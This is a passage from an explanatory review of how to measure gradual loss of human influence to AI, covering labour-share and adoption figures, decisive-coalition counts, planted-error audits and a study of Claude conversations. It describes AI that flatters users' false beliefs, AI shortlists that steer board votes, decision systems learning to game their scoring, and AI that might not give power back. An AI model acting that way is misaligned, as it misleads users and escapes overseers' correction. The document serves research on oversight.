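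His argument still matters for detection, because if most of the world shares one culture, nobody has an independent culture to compare it with. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people increasingly inherit abstract values instead of specific rules. They have to infer an abstract value, such as fairness, from how others behave, and each person makes small errors in doing so. If these errors were independent, they would tend to cancel out across a population. But people often learn from the same films, songs and historical events, so many of them make the same error, as in the example of the 400 offices. A few popular chatbots could become another shared source.

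Hanson supports his account with a broad historical sketch but does not measure how fast culture drifts. Some of his other examples, such as excessive regulation and education spending, depend on political judgements that many people would dispute. A reader commented on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that most people from 1500 would be horrified to see women voting and owning land. By their standards, the past five centuries have been a disaster, but few people today would want to reverse those changes.

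### When AI does the measuring and reporting

So far, the people on the panel have read the decisions themselves. A busy agency would probably have AI choose the sample, summarise the files and draft the annual report. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for people to review without relying on more AI. If the AI that summarises a claim misses the same unusual circumstances as the AI that rejected it, the rejection will look correct to the panel, even if neither system is deceptive.

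AI can also change the evidence used to study public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing Chat developed an emotionally volatile character called Sydney in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people noticed Sydney because it was strange. A slight preference in the wording or opinions of AI-written text could spread the same way and attract much less attention. A researcher who used online posts to track public values would then partly be measuring the output of AI.

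AI institutions would not necessarily be harder to inspect than human ones. Clarke suggested that people who tamper with a measure often get caught because outsiders can understand human institutions fairly well, whereas machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that researchers can examine an AI system much more closely than a human brain. He therefore thought that replacing officials with AI systems one by one would make little difference to how easily an institution could be inspected, though a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand.

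Another commenter, Ofer, objected that we can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke accepted Shah's distinction but added that competition might favour ways of organising AI systems that people find harder to follow. Shah also expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, and many now do. This helps reviewers, as long as the systems' explanations match the real causes of their decisions. Inspectors can test AI reviewers directly, for instance by planting errors for them to find.

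### Attention goes to visible crises

A clear signal of drift helps only if someone acts on it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that AI will make governments pay even more attention to visible crises and less to slow problems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Sahoo hypothesizes that systems designed to hold people's attention will amplify sudden, emotional events, and that governments will respond by moving money and experts from prevention to emergencies. Under this hypothesis, officials will delegate more to AI as their skills weaken, and will eventually lose the ability to challenge its recommendations.

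Much of the support comes from a simulation. Each year, officials' capacity to challenge AI falls by up to 8%, depending on how many decisions they delegate, and by another 9% if they don't use it. Sahoo bases these rates on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and fading skills. The simulated institutions reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years at these rates, and after 8 to 50 years at others. The basic equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, yet Sahoo treats reaching that point in every case as a sign of robustness. The simulation shows how fast capacity would decline if the hypothesis were true, but it can't test the hypothesis.

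The other evidence for the hypothesis is a study of the US federal budget. Sahoo calculates that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. He also reports that it fell from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. These percentages can't be right as stated, because they imply a total budget of about $175 billion, and the government spends trillions. They may refer to a much smaller category of spending. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they come from one country and show no effect of AI, so the hypothesis remains largely untested.

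Acute incidents are easier to notice than slow drift. Suppose criminals break into the benefits agency's computers and publish claimants' bank details. The attack has a date, and its victims have a reason to investigate. But a claimant whom the agency wrongly rejects may never learn that an official would once have approved the claim. This difference explains why people notice acute incidents sooner, but it doesn't show that, as Sahoo proposes, such incidents draw attention away from slow drift.

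Clarke thinks people might have acted together on climate change sooner if its effects had appeared faster, because very slow change produces no warning that people take seriously. But very fast change may leave no time to respond. He is unsure where AI will fall between these extremes, and suggests that researchers describe the early warnings they expect so that institutions can recognise them.

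### Could better monitoring keep up?

People could probably overcome some of these obstacles. AI makes it much cheaper to read documents, so the benefits agency could check every decision instead of a sample. Suppose it produced a score every month, with the same random error as before and no correlation between months. The wait to detect the drift would fall from 11 years to about five, by which time the score would have dropped by only 2.5 points. However, more data reduces random error without correcting for shifts in people's standards, so if those standards absorbed 90% of the drift, the wait would still be about 23 years.

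People inside institutions have also exposed gamed measures. In Clarke's CompStat example, police officers told interviewers that crime had fallen much less than the official figures showed. An agency with no human officials would lose this source of information. It might instead have detailed records of every decision, which could be even more useful if outsiders were allowed to read them.

Any single act of delegation to AI may look reasonable, so Boudreaux wants people to watch trends over time. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. An audit before a model's release could warn of problems early, but people would still have to check the model's actual effects once it was in use.

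AI could also help with moving standards. The benefits agency could keep an unchanged copy of an AI model and have it score a sample of decisions every year. The model might be biased, but its biases would stay the same, like the error of a scale that always reads two kilos too high. The agency would have to keep the scores away from the AI that decides claims, which could otherwise learn to make decisions that score well. It would also need people to review the results, because a model that applied the values of 2026 forever would count moral progress as drift.

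## Which indicators would show that people are losing influence over the economy and the state?

A panel that scores an agency's decisions needs a standard for what people want, and that standard can change. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring influence instead: who earns income, who can settle a decision and who could overturn it. They can compare these measures across decades even if people's values have changed. As in the town with the AI planning office, a fall in influence doesn't prove drift, but it weakens the forces that would correct a bad outcome.

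### Indicators for the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues would add AI's share of GDP to the usual split between labour and capital. Suppose a country earns 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. AI then takes over work worth 20. The national accounts would show 40 for labour and 60 for capital, the same as if landlords had raised rents by 20 at workers' expense. With a separate line for AI, the split would be 40, 40 and 20, so economists could tell the two cases apart.

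It is hard to decide what belongs on that line, because the money a firm pays for an AI service goes partly to wages for the provider's engineers, partly to the chipmaker and the power company, and partly to shareholders. However statisticians divide it, the result would show how much of the work AI does, but not who decides how to spend the proceeds.

Kulveit and colleagues want to track control by measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Spending is easier to track because payments leave records. But a manager who approves a monthly budget of $10 million for an AI purchasing agent has formally supervised all of the spending without reviewing any individual purchase. Decisions are harder to classify. If AI finds a company to buy, values it and drafts the terms, and the chief executive signs, the firm will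 probably record the acquisition as a human decision.

For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security agencies, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and the complexity of legislation. Complexity is a weak proxy for whether people can understand the law, since tax codes were long and obscure before AI. AI could also write short, clear laws that nobody had asked for. Giving citizens a new law and asking them what it requires would test their understanding more directly.

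Proposed cultural indicators include how many people have close relationships with AI, and how much widely consumed content people still create. The restriction to widely consumed content matters because if AI wrote 90% of new articles but readers spent 90% of their time on articles by people, counting articles would give the opposite impression from counting reading hours. Many works will also have both human and AI authors, which complicates either count.

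Kulveit and colleagues propose these indicators as a research agenda and give no measurements or danger thresholds for them. They leave open where any tipping points lie and how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence. They also want early warnings of feedback between the systems, for instance by tracking AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, is meant to collect such indicators.

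### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes a more exact approach. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central idea is a decisive coalition, a group of decision-makers that can settle a choice whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

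Suppose a town's water company has a board of five people who decide by majority vote. Any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions. If the company replaces members with AI agents, there are still ten, but their composition changes:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
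|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold three of the five seats, but only one of the ten possible three-member coalitions is all human, so the three people can outvote the AI agents only if they all agree. The first replacement of a person by an AI agent removes six all-human coalitions, the second removes three, and the third removes one. Someone who watched only for people to lose their majority would therefore miss most of the change.

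Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. Composition shows what they call AI enfranchisement, in which AI gains decision-making power, as in the table. It would not show human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the company cut its board from five people to three and added no AI, every coalition would still be all human, but two people could settle a decision instead of three.

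When votes are unequal, people's share of board seats can overstate their influence. Suppose a board has four people with one vote each and an AI agent with three votes. A majority is four of the seven votes. The AI agent can reach it with any one person, but people can overrule the agent only if all four vote together, even though they hold 80% of the seats.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, as in the simplest case, a dictatorship. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest measuring how far an institution is from it. But the description also fits a board of five people that acts only by unanimous consent, since its one minimal coalition is the whole board. An auditor would also have to look at who is in that coalition and whether anyone outside it could change the rules.

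The model is most useful for institutions with written voting rules, such as company boards, courts and parliamentary committees, where an auditor can count the members. Most economic influence is not held by a defined set of members. Millions of shoppers affect what a supermarket sells, but no particular group of them can decide it.

### When AI chooses the options

In agenda control, Moon and Boudreaux's third pathway, AI shapes the options without a vote, so the coalition counts do not change.

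Suppose the water company's board again has five human members, who can repair old pipes, build a reservoir or install smart meters. They rank the projects as follows:

- Two members prefer pipes, then the reservoir, then meters.
- Two members prefer the reservoir, then meters, then pipes.
- One member prefers meters, then pipes, then the reservoir.

An AI system shortlists two of three projects, and a board of five people votes between them. Pipes beat the reservoir by three votes to two, the reservoir beats meters by four to one, and meters beat pipes by three to two. The AI system can therefore make any of the three projects win by choosing which one to leave out, even though every member votes honestly and all ten minimal winning coalitions, each with three members, are made up of humans.

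This is an extreme case, because the majority's preferences form a cycle. If one project would beat each of the others, the AI system could keep it from winning only by leaving it off the list. But that may be easy when the full list has 200 projects and no board member has time to read it.

Agenda control therefore needs its own measure. For a random sample of decisions, the company could show the board both the AI shortlist and the projects it left out. If members chose an omitted project in 15 of 50 trials, the shortlist would be changing about 30% of decisions, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Human staff also leave out good options, so the company would need to test their shortlists the same way for comparison. The method fails if AI invents the options, because there is no full list to compare with the shortlist. A separate team of people could then draft some alternatives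 without seeing the AI's.

In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests other trends to watch: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system has authority over. These are practical measures, but override rates are ambiguous. Suppose officials override 50 of 1,000 recommendations one year and 10 of 1,000 a few years later. The drop could mean that the AI's errors fell from 100 to 20 and officials still catch half of them, or that it still makes 100 errors and officials now catch only 10.

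### Workers' share of income

Few of these indicators have regular official figures, so most of the available evidence concerns income and the adoption of AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has calculated labour's share of business output since 1947, and its *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports a record low. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also describes the first estimate for the third quarter, 53.0%, as the lowest on record. Both can be right only if the Bureau later revised the second-quarter figure upward, so quarterly changes of a few tenths of a point mean little. The longer decline is clearer, with the share averaging about 55.6% so far this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report.

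Commerce Department figures for the whole economy show a similar low. Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give, because economists define labour income differently. For example, they disagree about how much of a self-employed plumber's earnings to count as pay.

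Relative disempowerment would begin with labour's share of income falling while workers' real pay still rose. The Tribune reports that over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, while hourly output rose by 2.1%. If the prices of what businesses sell rose as fast as consumer prices, labour's share fell by about 1.1%, or 0.6 percentage points.

Whether AI caused the decline is much less clear. Raymond Robertson, an economist quoted by UA.News, blames a shift of income towards capital and automation in general. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. AI therefore probably explains little of the decline up to early 2026, unless its effects were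 concentrated in a few very large firms. The same executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, so AI's past effects may be a poor guide to its future ones.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). It was 22% in July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

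The newest reading is slightly lower, but a change of wording makes it hard to interpret. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the Census Bureau changed its question the following month. In the next round, 24.2% of firms said yes, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the increase in "do not know" answers.

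An earlier change to the wording mattered much more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and it then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the answers of firms with at least 250 employees. The share saying yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, mostly because the new question covered more activities. The later rise, to 40.7% by October 2026, is more informative because the question stayed the same.

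*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used the broader question between November 2025 and January 2026 and found AI adoption at 32% of firms when weighted by employment and 18% when every firm counted equally. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* relied on the older question and reported that adoption had stalled at 11%, also weighted by employment.

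Results also depend on whom researchers ask:

- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms that reported using AI.
- Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI.
- More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

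Someone who compared the Census figure for one year with the executives' figure for the next would see an enormous change that never happened.

Firms' own plans have been a fairly good guide to adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that in early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it by the end of June. The working paper's respondents expected 22% by mid-2026, which was also right. Such forecasts could give governments several months' notice of wider use, but they would not show what firms will let AI decide.

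Most use still appears shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, and the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. In a survey of businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These firms don't represent all small businesses.

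AI agents are more relevant to the concern about delegated decisions because they act as well as advise. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

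| Indicator | Latest reading | What a change could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US business output | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune) | A fall means employers depend less on workers, who then have less income to spend | Rents, market power or a boom in profits can lower it without AI |
| US household consumption | About 70% of GDP, in 2024 data (Kulveit and colleagues) | A fall means production serves households less | A boom in data-centre construction can lower it for a while, and state payments can keep it high after people lose their jobs |
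| US firms using AI | 24.2%, October 2026 (IBTimes UK) | A rise means more firms could delegate decisions | A firm that drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that lets AI run its purchasing |
| Large firms scaling agents | 40%, August 2026 (McKinsey) | A rise means AI takes more actions in large companies | "Scaling" can describe routine tasks under close supervision |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 (Anthropic) | A rise means people direct less of the work of building AI | The company rates itself, with its own models, and people still supervise |

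### Adoption is not disempowerment

The main objection to such figures, raised in the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many proposed metrics don't distinguish between uses of AI that give people more power and uses that take it away. For example, if everyone used AI to write code, programmers might have lost control of their software, or they might be building things they could never have built before.

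The objection is strongest against the Census figure. A baker who asks a chatbot to compare flour prices before choosing a supplier would answer yes, and so would a lender that lets AI approve every loan without anyone reading the files. The baker has gained influence over the business, while the lender's staff have lost it. McKinsey's figure has the same weakness, although agents at least take actions. It would be more useful if firms also reported which actions their agents can take without approval and how large those actions are.

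Anthropic's figure of 26% comes closer to measuring a loss of influence, because AI has more control when it leads a task than when it helps with one. But researchers could still be choosing the questions and testing many more ideas than before. It would be more worrying if they could no longer explain why an experiment had worked or say which result would make them stop.

AI's share of GDP would also be a poor indicator of lost influence, because a country in which AI did half the work could still serve its people very well if they owned the AI systems and decided what to produce. Unsupervised spending by AI agents is a better indicator because it measures purchases that people have stopped checking, but it includes harmless ones, such as reordering printer paper. Ranking purchases by size and by how easily the company could cancel them would help identify the ones that matter.

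The objection applies less to the income measures because they don't count AI use. If labour's share of income falls, employers have less to lose from a strike, whatever caused the fall. But the influence may have moved to other people, such as shareholders, rather than to AI. Household consumption has a different problem, because groceries that an AI assistant chooses for a family still count as household spending. A steady 70% share therefore can't show that people still choose what the economy produces.

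Cultural and legal indicators are less reliable, because AI-made art and complicated laws don't necessarily mean that people have less influence. A person who writes a song with AI may express an idea she previously lacked the training to express, and a citizen with a good AI adviser may understand a complicated law better than her grandparents understood simpler ones.

Even the composition of decisive coalitions can be a misleading indicator of human influence. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers investors in mutual funds, who usually rely on asset managers to cast their votes at company meetings. If AI representatives voted as each investor wished, a simple count would record a loss of human influence, because the votes would pass from human managers to AI, even though the investors would have gained influence. Similarly, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal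 Political Proxy* suggests that AI could help people vote on more ballot initiatives, but notes that this depends heavily on trust.

The count can also be falsely reassuring. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders avoid human checks and balances. An auditor who checked only whether people held the power to decide would still find a human leader in charge. Measuring the coalition's size would reveal the problem, because the coalition would no longer include the thousands of officials who could once have refused an order.

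### Evidence that people still have control

The forum post suggests several measures to supplement adoption figures. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job and ask whether they feel in control. Interviews are cheap, but people may feel in control of a choice even when AI has already narrowed their options. Researchers could also test whether users can predict what a system will do. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. A commenter adds the example of a piano, which lets a composer work with sounds that no voice could produce and responds in ways a pianist can learn.

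Prediction matters because having many options gives people little influence if they can't tell what each option will do. After mentioning formal measures of power, the post includes an example in which an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could in principle bring about almost any outcome but has no way to choose which one.

Another suggestion is to send people AI decisions they ought to reject and see whether they merely rubber-stamp them. Such tests could separate the two explanations for a falling override rate. A commenter warns that the tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect. An official may also spot a planted error but do nothing about a real one, because reporting it could expose the agency to legal liability.

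A broader test is whether outcomes still change when people want something different. Suppose that before a government adopted AI, a 10-point rise in public support for a policy raised its chance of becoming law by 6 points, and that ten years later the same rise adds only 1 point. People would have lost influence, however much AI the government used. This comparison would quantify what Kulveit and colleagues call the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms. Researchers would need data on many policies and would have to account for other changes, such as a new electoral system. They could also miss a loss of influence if AI shaped public opinion first, because laws would then follow opinion closely.

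It would take a combination of indicators to show that people are losing influence. For example, the case would be strong if a benefits agency used more AI, its officials caught fewer planted errors, and its decisions stopped responding to new laws. Greater AI use alone would be little reason for concern yet. Almost all the current figures are similarly limited. They show that AI use is spreading and that workers' share of US income is unusually low, but they don't establish that AI has already reduced people's influence.

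### Keeping people in the decision, and a way back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The levels would differ by area, depending on what makes a decision legitimate and how easily people could reverse it. They also want developers to test how new AI models affect human decision-making, and organisations to track how the makeup of decisive coalitions changes over time.

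The number of human members a board needs depends on how the threshold is worded. If every majority on the water company's five-member board must include at least one person, three human members are enough, because the two AI agents can't form a majority alone. But one person and both AI agents can still outvote the other two people. If people must be able to win a vote even when one of them disagrees, the board needs four human members. Neither rule limits AI control of the agenda, since even an all-human board can be choosing from a shortlist drawn up by an AI.

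The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a standard that comes closer to covering shortlists. Under it, decisions involving AI must stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest. A resident could then ask who approved the shortlist and what it left out, but would still need the time and knowledge to use this right to object.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says this might become impossible for reasons similar to Clarke's: lost skills, the cost of removing AI, and AI systems that might not give power back.

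An agency could run drills to measure how much work its officials can still do without AI. Suppose a benefits agency normally decides 1,000 claims a day with AI. Once a year, it switches the AI off for a week, and its 20 remaining officials decide 15 claims each per day, for a total of 300, or 30% of the usual number. If the figure had been 50% two years earlier, the agency would know that it was becoming less able to work without AI. It should also check the quality of those decisions, since tired officials might reach 300 by approving everything. A drill can't show whether ministers would ever order a real return to human decisions.

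Skills might fade fastest where AI works best. In a model built by researchers at MIT, AI agents give people good information and so reduce their incentive to learn. Because individual learning also adds to the knowledge a community shares, that shared knowledge declines. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, but with very accurate agents the loss of knowledge outweighs the benefit, and there can be a tipping point. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an agency shouldn't cancel its drills just because the AI has stopped making mistakes.

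All of this costs money. The benefits agency has to pay officials it doesn't need on an ordinary day, and the water company may lose customers to a rival that decides faster. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to evade such limits grows with the value they sacrifice, and that companies may hand authority to AI regardless of the law. Countries face the same pressure. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may become those where people have the least influence.

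The pressure to drop human review is probably weaker where decisions are few and important. A parliament that passes 100 laws a year can have people debate each one, but for a bank that makes 100,000 lending decisions a day, human review would be very expensive. Speed can matter even for rare decisions, though, especially in war.

Evasion might also not show up in the indicators. The water company could meet a threshold by appointing five people, paying them well and expecting them to sign whatever the AI recommends. All ten minimal coalitions would then be human. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, though possibly important ones while people look for something more robust.

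## What can records of AI behaviour and of its users reveal?

A board that signs whatever its AI recommends still looks fully human in a count of coalitions. To tell whether its members use their own judgement, an auditor needs records of individual decisions that show what the AI advised and what people did when the advice was wrong.

### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

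Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort a belief. It might press them to put the economy first when that isn't their view, which would distort a value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which would distort an action once they sent it.

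This definition is narrower than the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars is not disempowered. A worker who has lost her job to AI is not disempowered either if she understands her situation and responds to it according to her own values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, they defined this potential as moderate if a user regularly asks the AI to judge what is right or wrong, and as severe if the user systematically hands moral judgement over to it. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that disempowerment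 had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the AI could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it became real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 7,200 conversations | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 7,883 conversations | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 13,172 conversations | 0.018% of conversations |

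Severe cases were rare, but if an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The AI usually agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, for instance that colleagues were spying on them, rather than inventing anything. When people delegated actions to the AI, they most often asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives. Some sent the messages and then told Claude they regretted it.

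The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the overall rate could fall just because programmers used Claude more, even if the advice people received about their marriages stayed the same.

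### What transcripts can't show

The potential for disempowerment does not always lead to harm. The researchers point out that doctors have similar power over their patients' beliefs and choices, and most people are glad to have a doctor. The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because they include only people who revealed it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell Claude. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

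Transcripts also don't show what people would have done without AI. A man who lets Claude write his break-up message might otherwise have asked a friend.

Rating errors matter more when the event is rare. If Opus wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076% in the table. In the researchers' comparison, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against reading the figures as precise estimates. Anthropic's models also rated Anthropic's own product. However, the researchers have published their instructions to the models, so outsiders can repeat the work on other assistants.

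### A rise over one year, and users who approved

A single week of data can't show drift, so the researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The sharp rise began shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Personal topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate increased within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, as the models made fewer technical mistakes, programmers may have sent fewer complaints, leaving personal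 conversations as a larger share of the sample. Drift would produce a trend like this, but the researchers can't attribute it to any one of these causes.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which the AI had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, and the same was true for value judgements and actions. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, since people who hold them don't know that anything is wrong.

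Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the response people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as responses picked at random, so training with that model would neither have caused nor corrected the problem on these prompts.

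### Planting errors for people to catch

A benefits agency can test its officials more directly by giving them files with known errors and recording how many they catch. Suppose its officials review decisions made by AI, and testers add 200 files a month in which the AI has overlooked something important, such as a disability. The officials catch 150 of the 200 in January and 110 of the 200 in December. The catch rate has fallen from 75% to 55%, or by 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

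√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.55 × 0.45/200) ≈ 0.047,

which gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 29 points. This is a clear signal within a year, whereas the citizens' panel described earlier needed about 11 years to detect a slow decline in the agency's decisions. With only 20 planted errors a month, the same fall would have an interval from −9 to 49 points, and the agency could conclude nothing.

The calculation treats every file as independent, but some officials are more careful than others. If ten officials each review 20 of the files, and results for the same official have a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens to about 7 to 33 points. The errors must also be equally hard to spot in both months. The agency should record false alarms too, because an official who rejected every decision would catch all the planted errors.

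Airports already use this method. Many countries require software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Screeners learn immediately when they have found a fake threat, and those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. Without the fake images, screeners would get hardly any feedback because real threats are so rare, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

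Planting errors also changes how well people search. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for an occasional letter T among L shapes. The students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers added extra trials with a known T and gave feedback. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the benefit was greater for the letter that the researchers planted more often. An agency that planted mostly overlooked disabilities would therefore make its officials better at finding them, and the catch rate would overstate how well they find other errors. Occasionally planting a few other kinds of error would give a fairer picture.

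### How easily do experts accept wrong advice?

Medical researchers have run similar tests with deliberately wrong AI advice, and some found very large effects. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong AI rating. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), when the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

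The effect looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures. These experts had also made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

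People can become worse at catching errors while their overall results improve. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with help from a language model. When the model's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians were more likely to accept correct advice, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such a source. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement, but its physicians would struggle to catch the model's errors if it later became worse.

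Small errors are harder to catch than large ones, which is a problem for detecting gradual drift. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

The agency might also use AI to do the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93, so using several different systems helps a lot. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This adds weight to the earlier worry about AI summaries that leave out a claimant's unusual circumstances.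 Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged correct passages.

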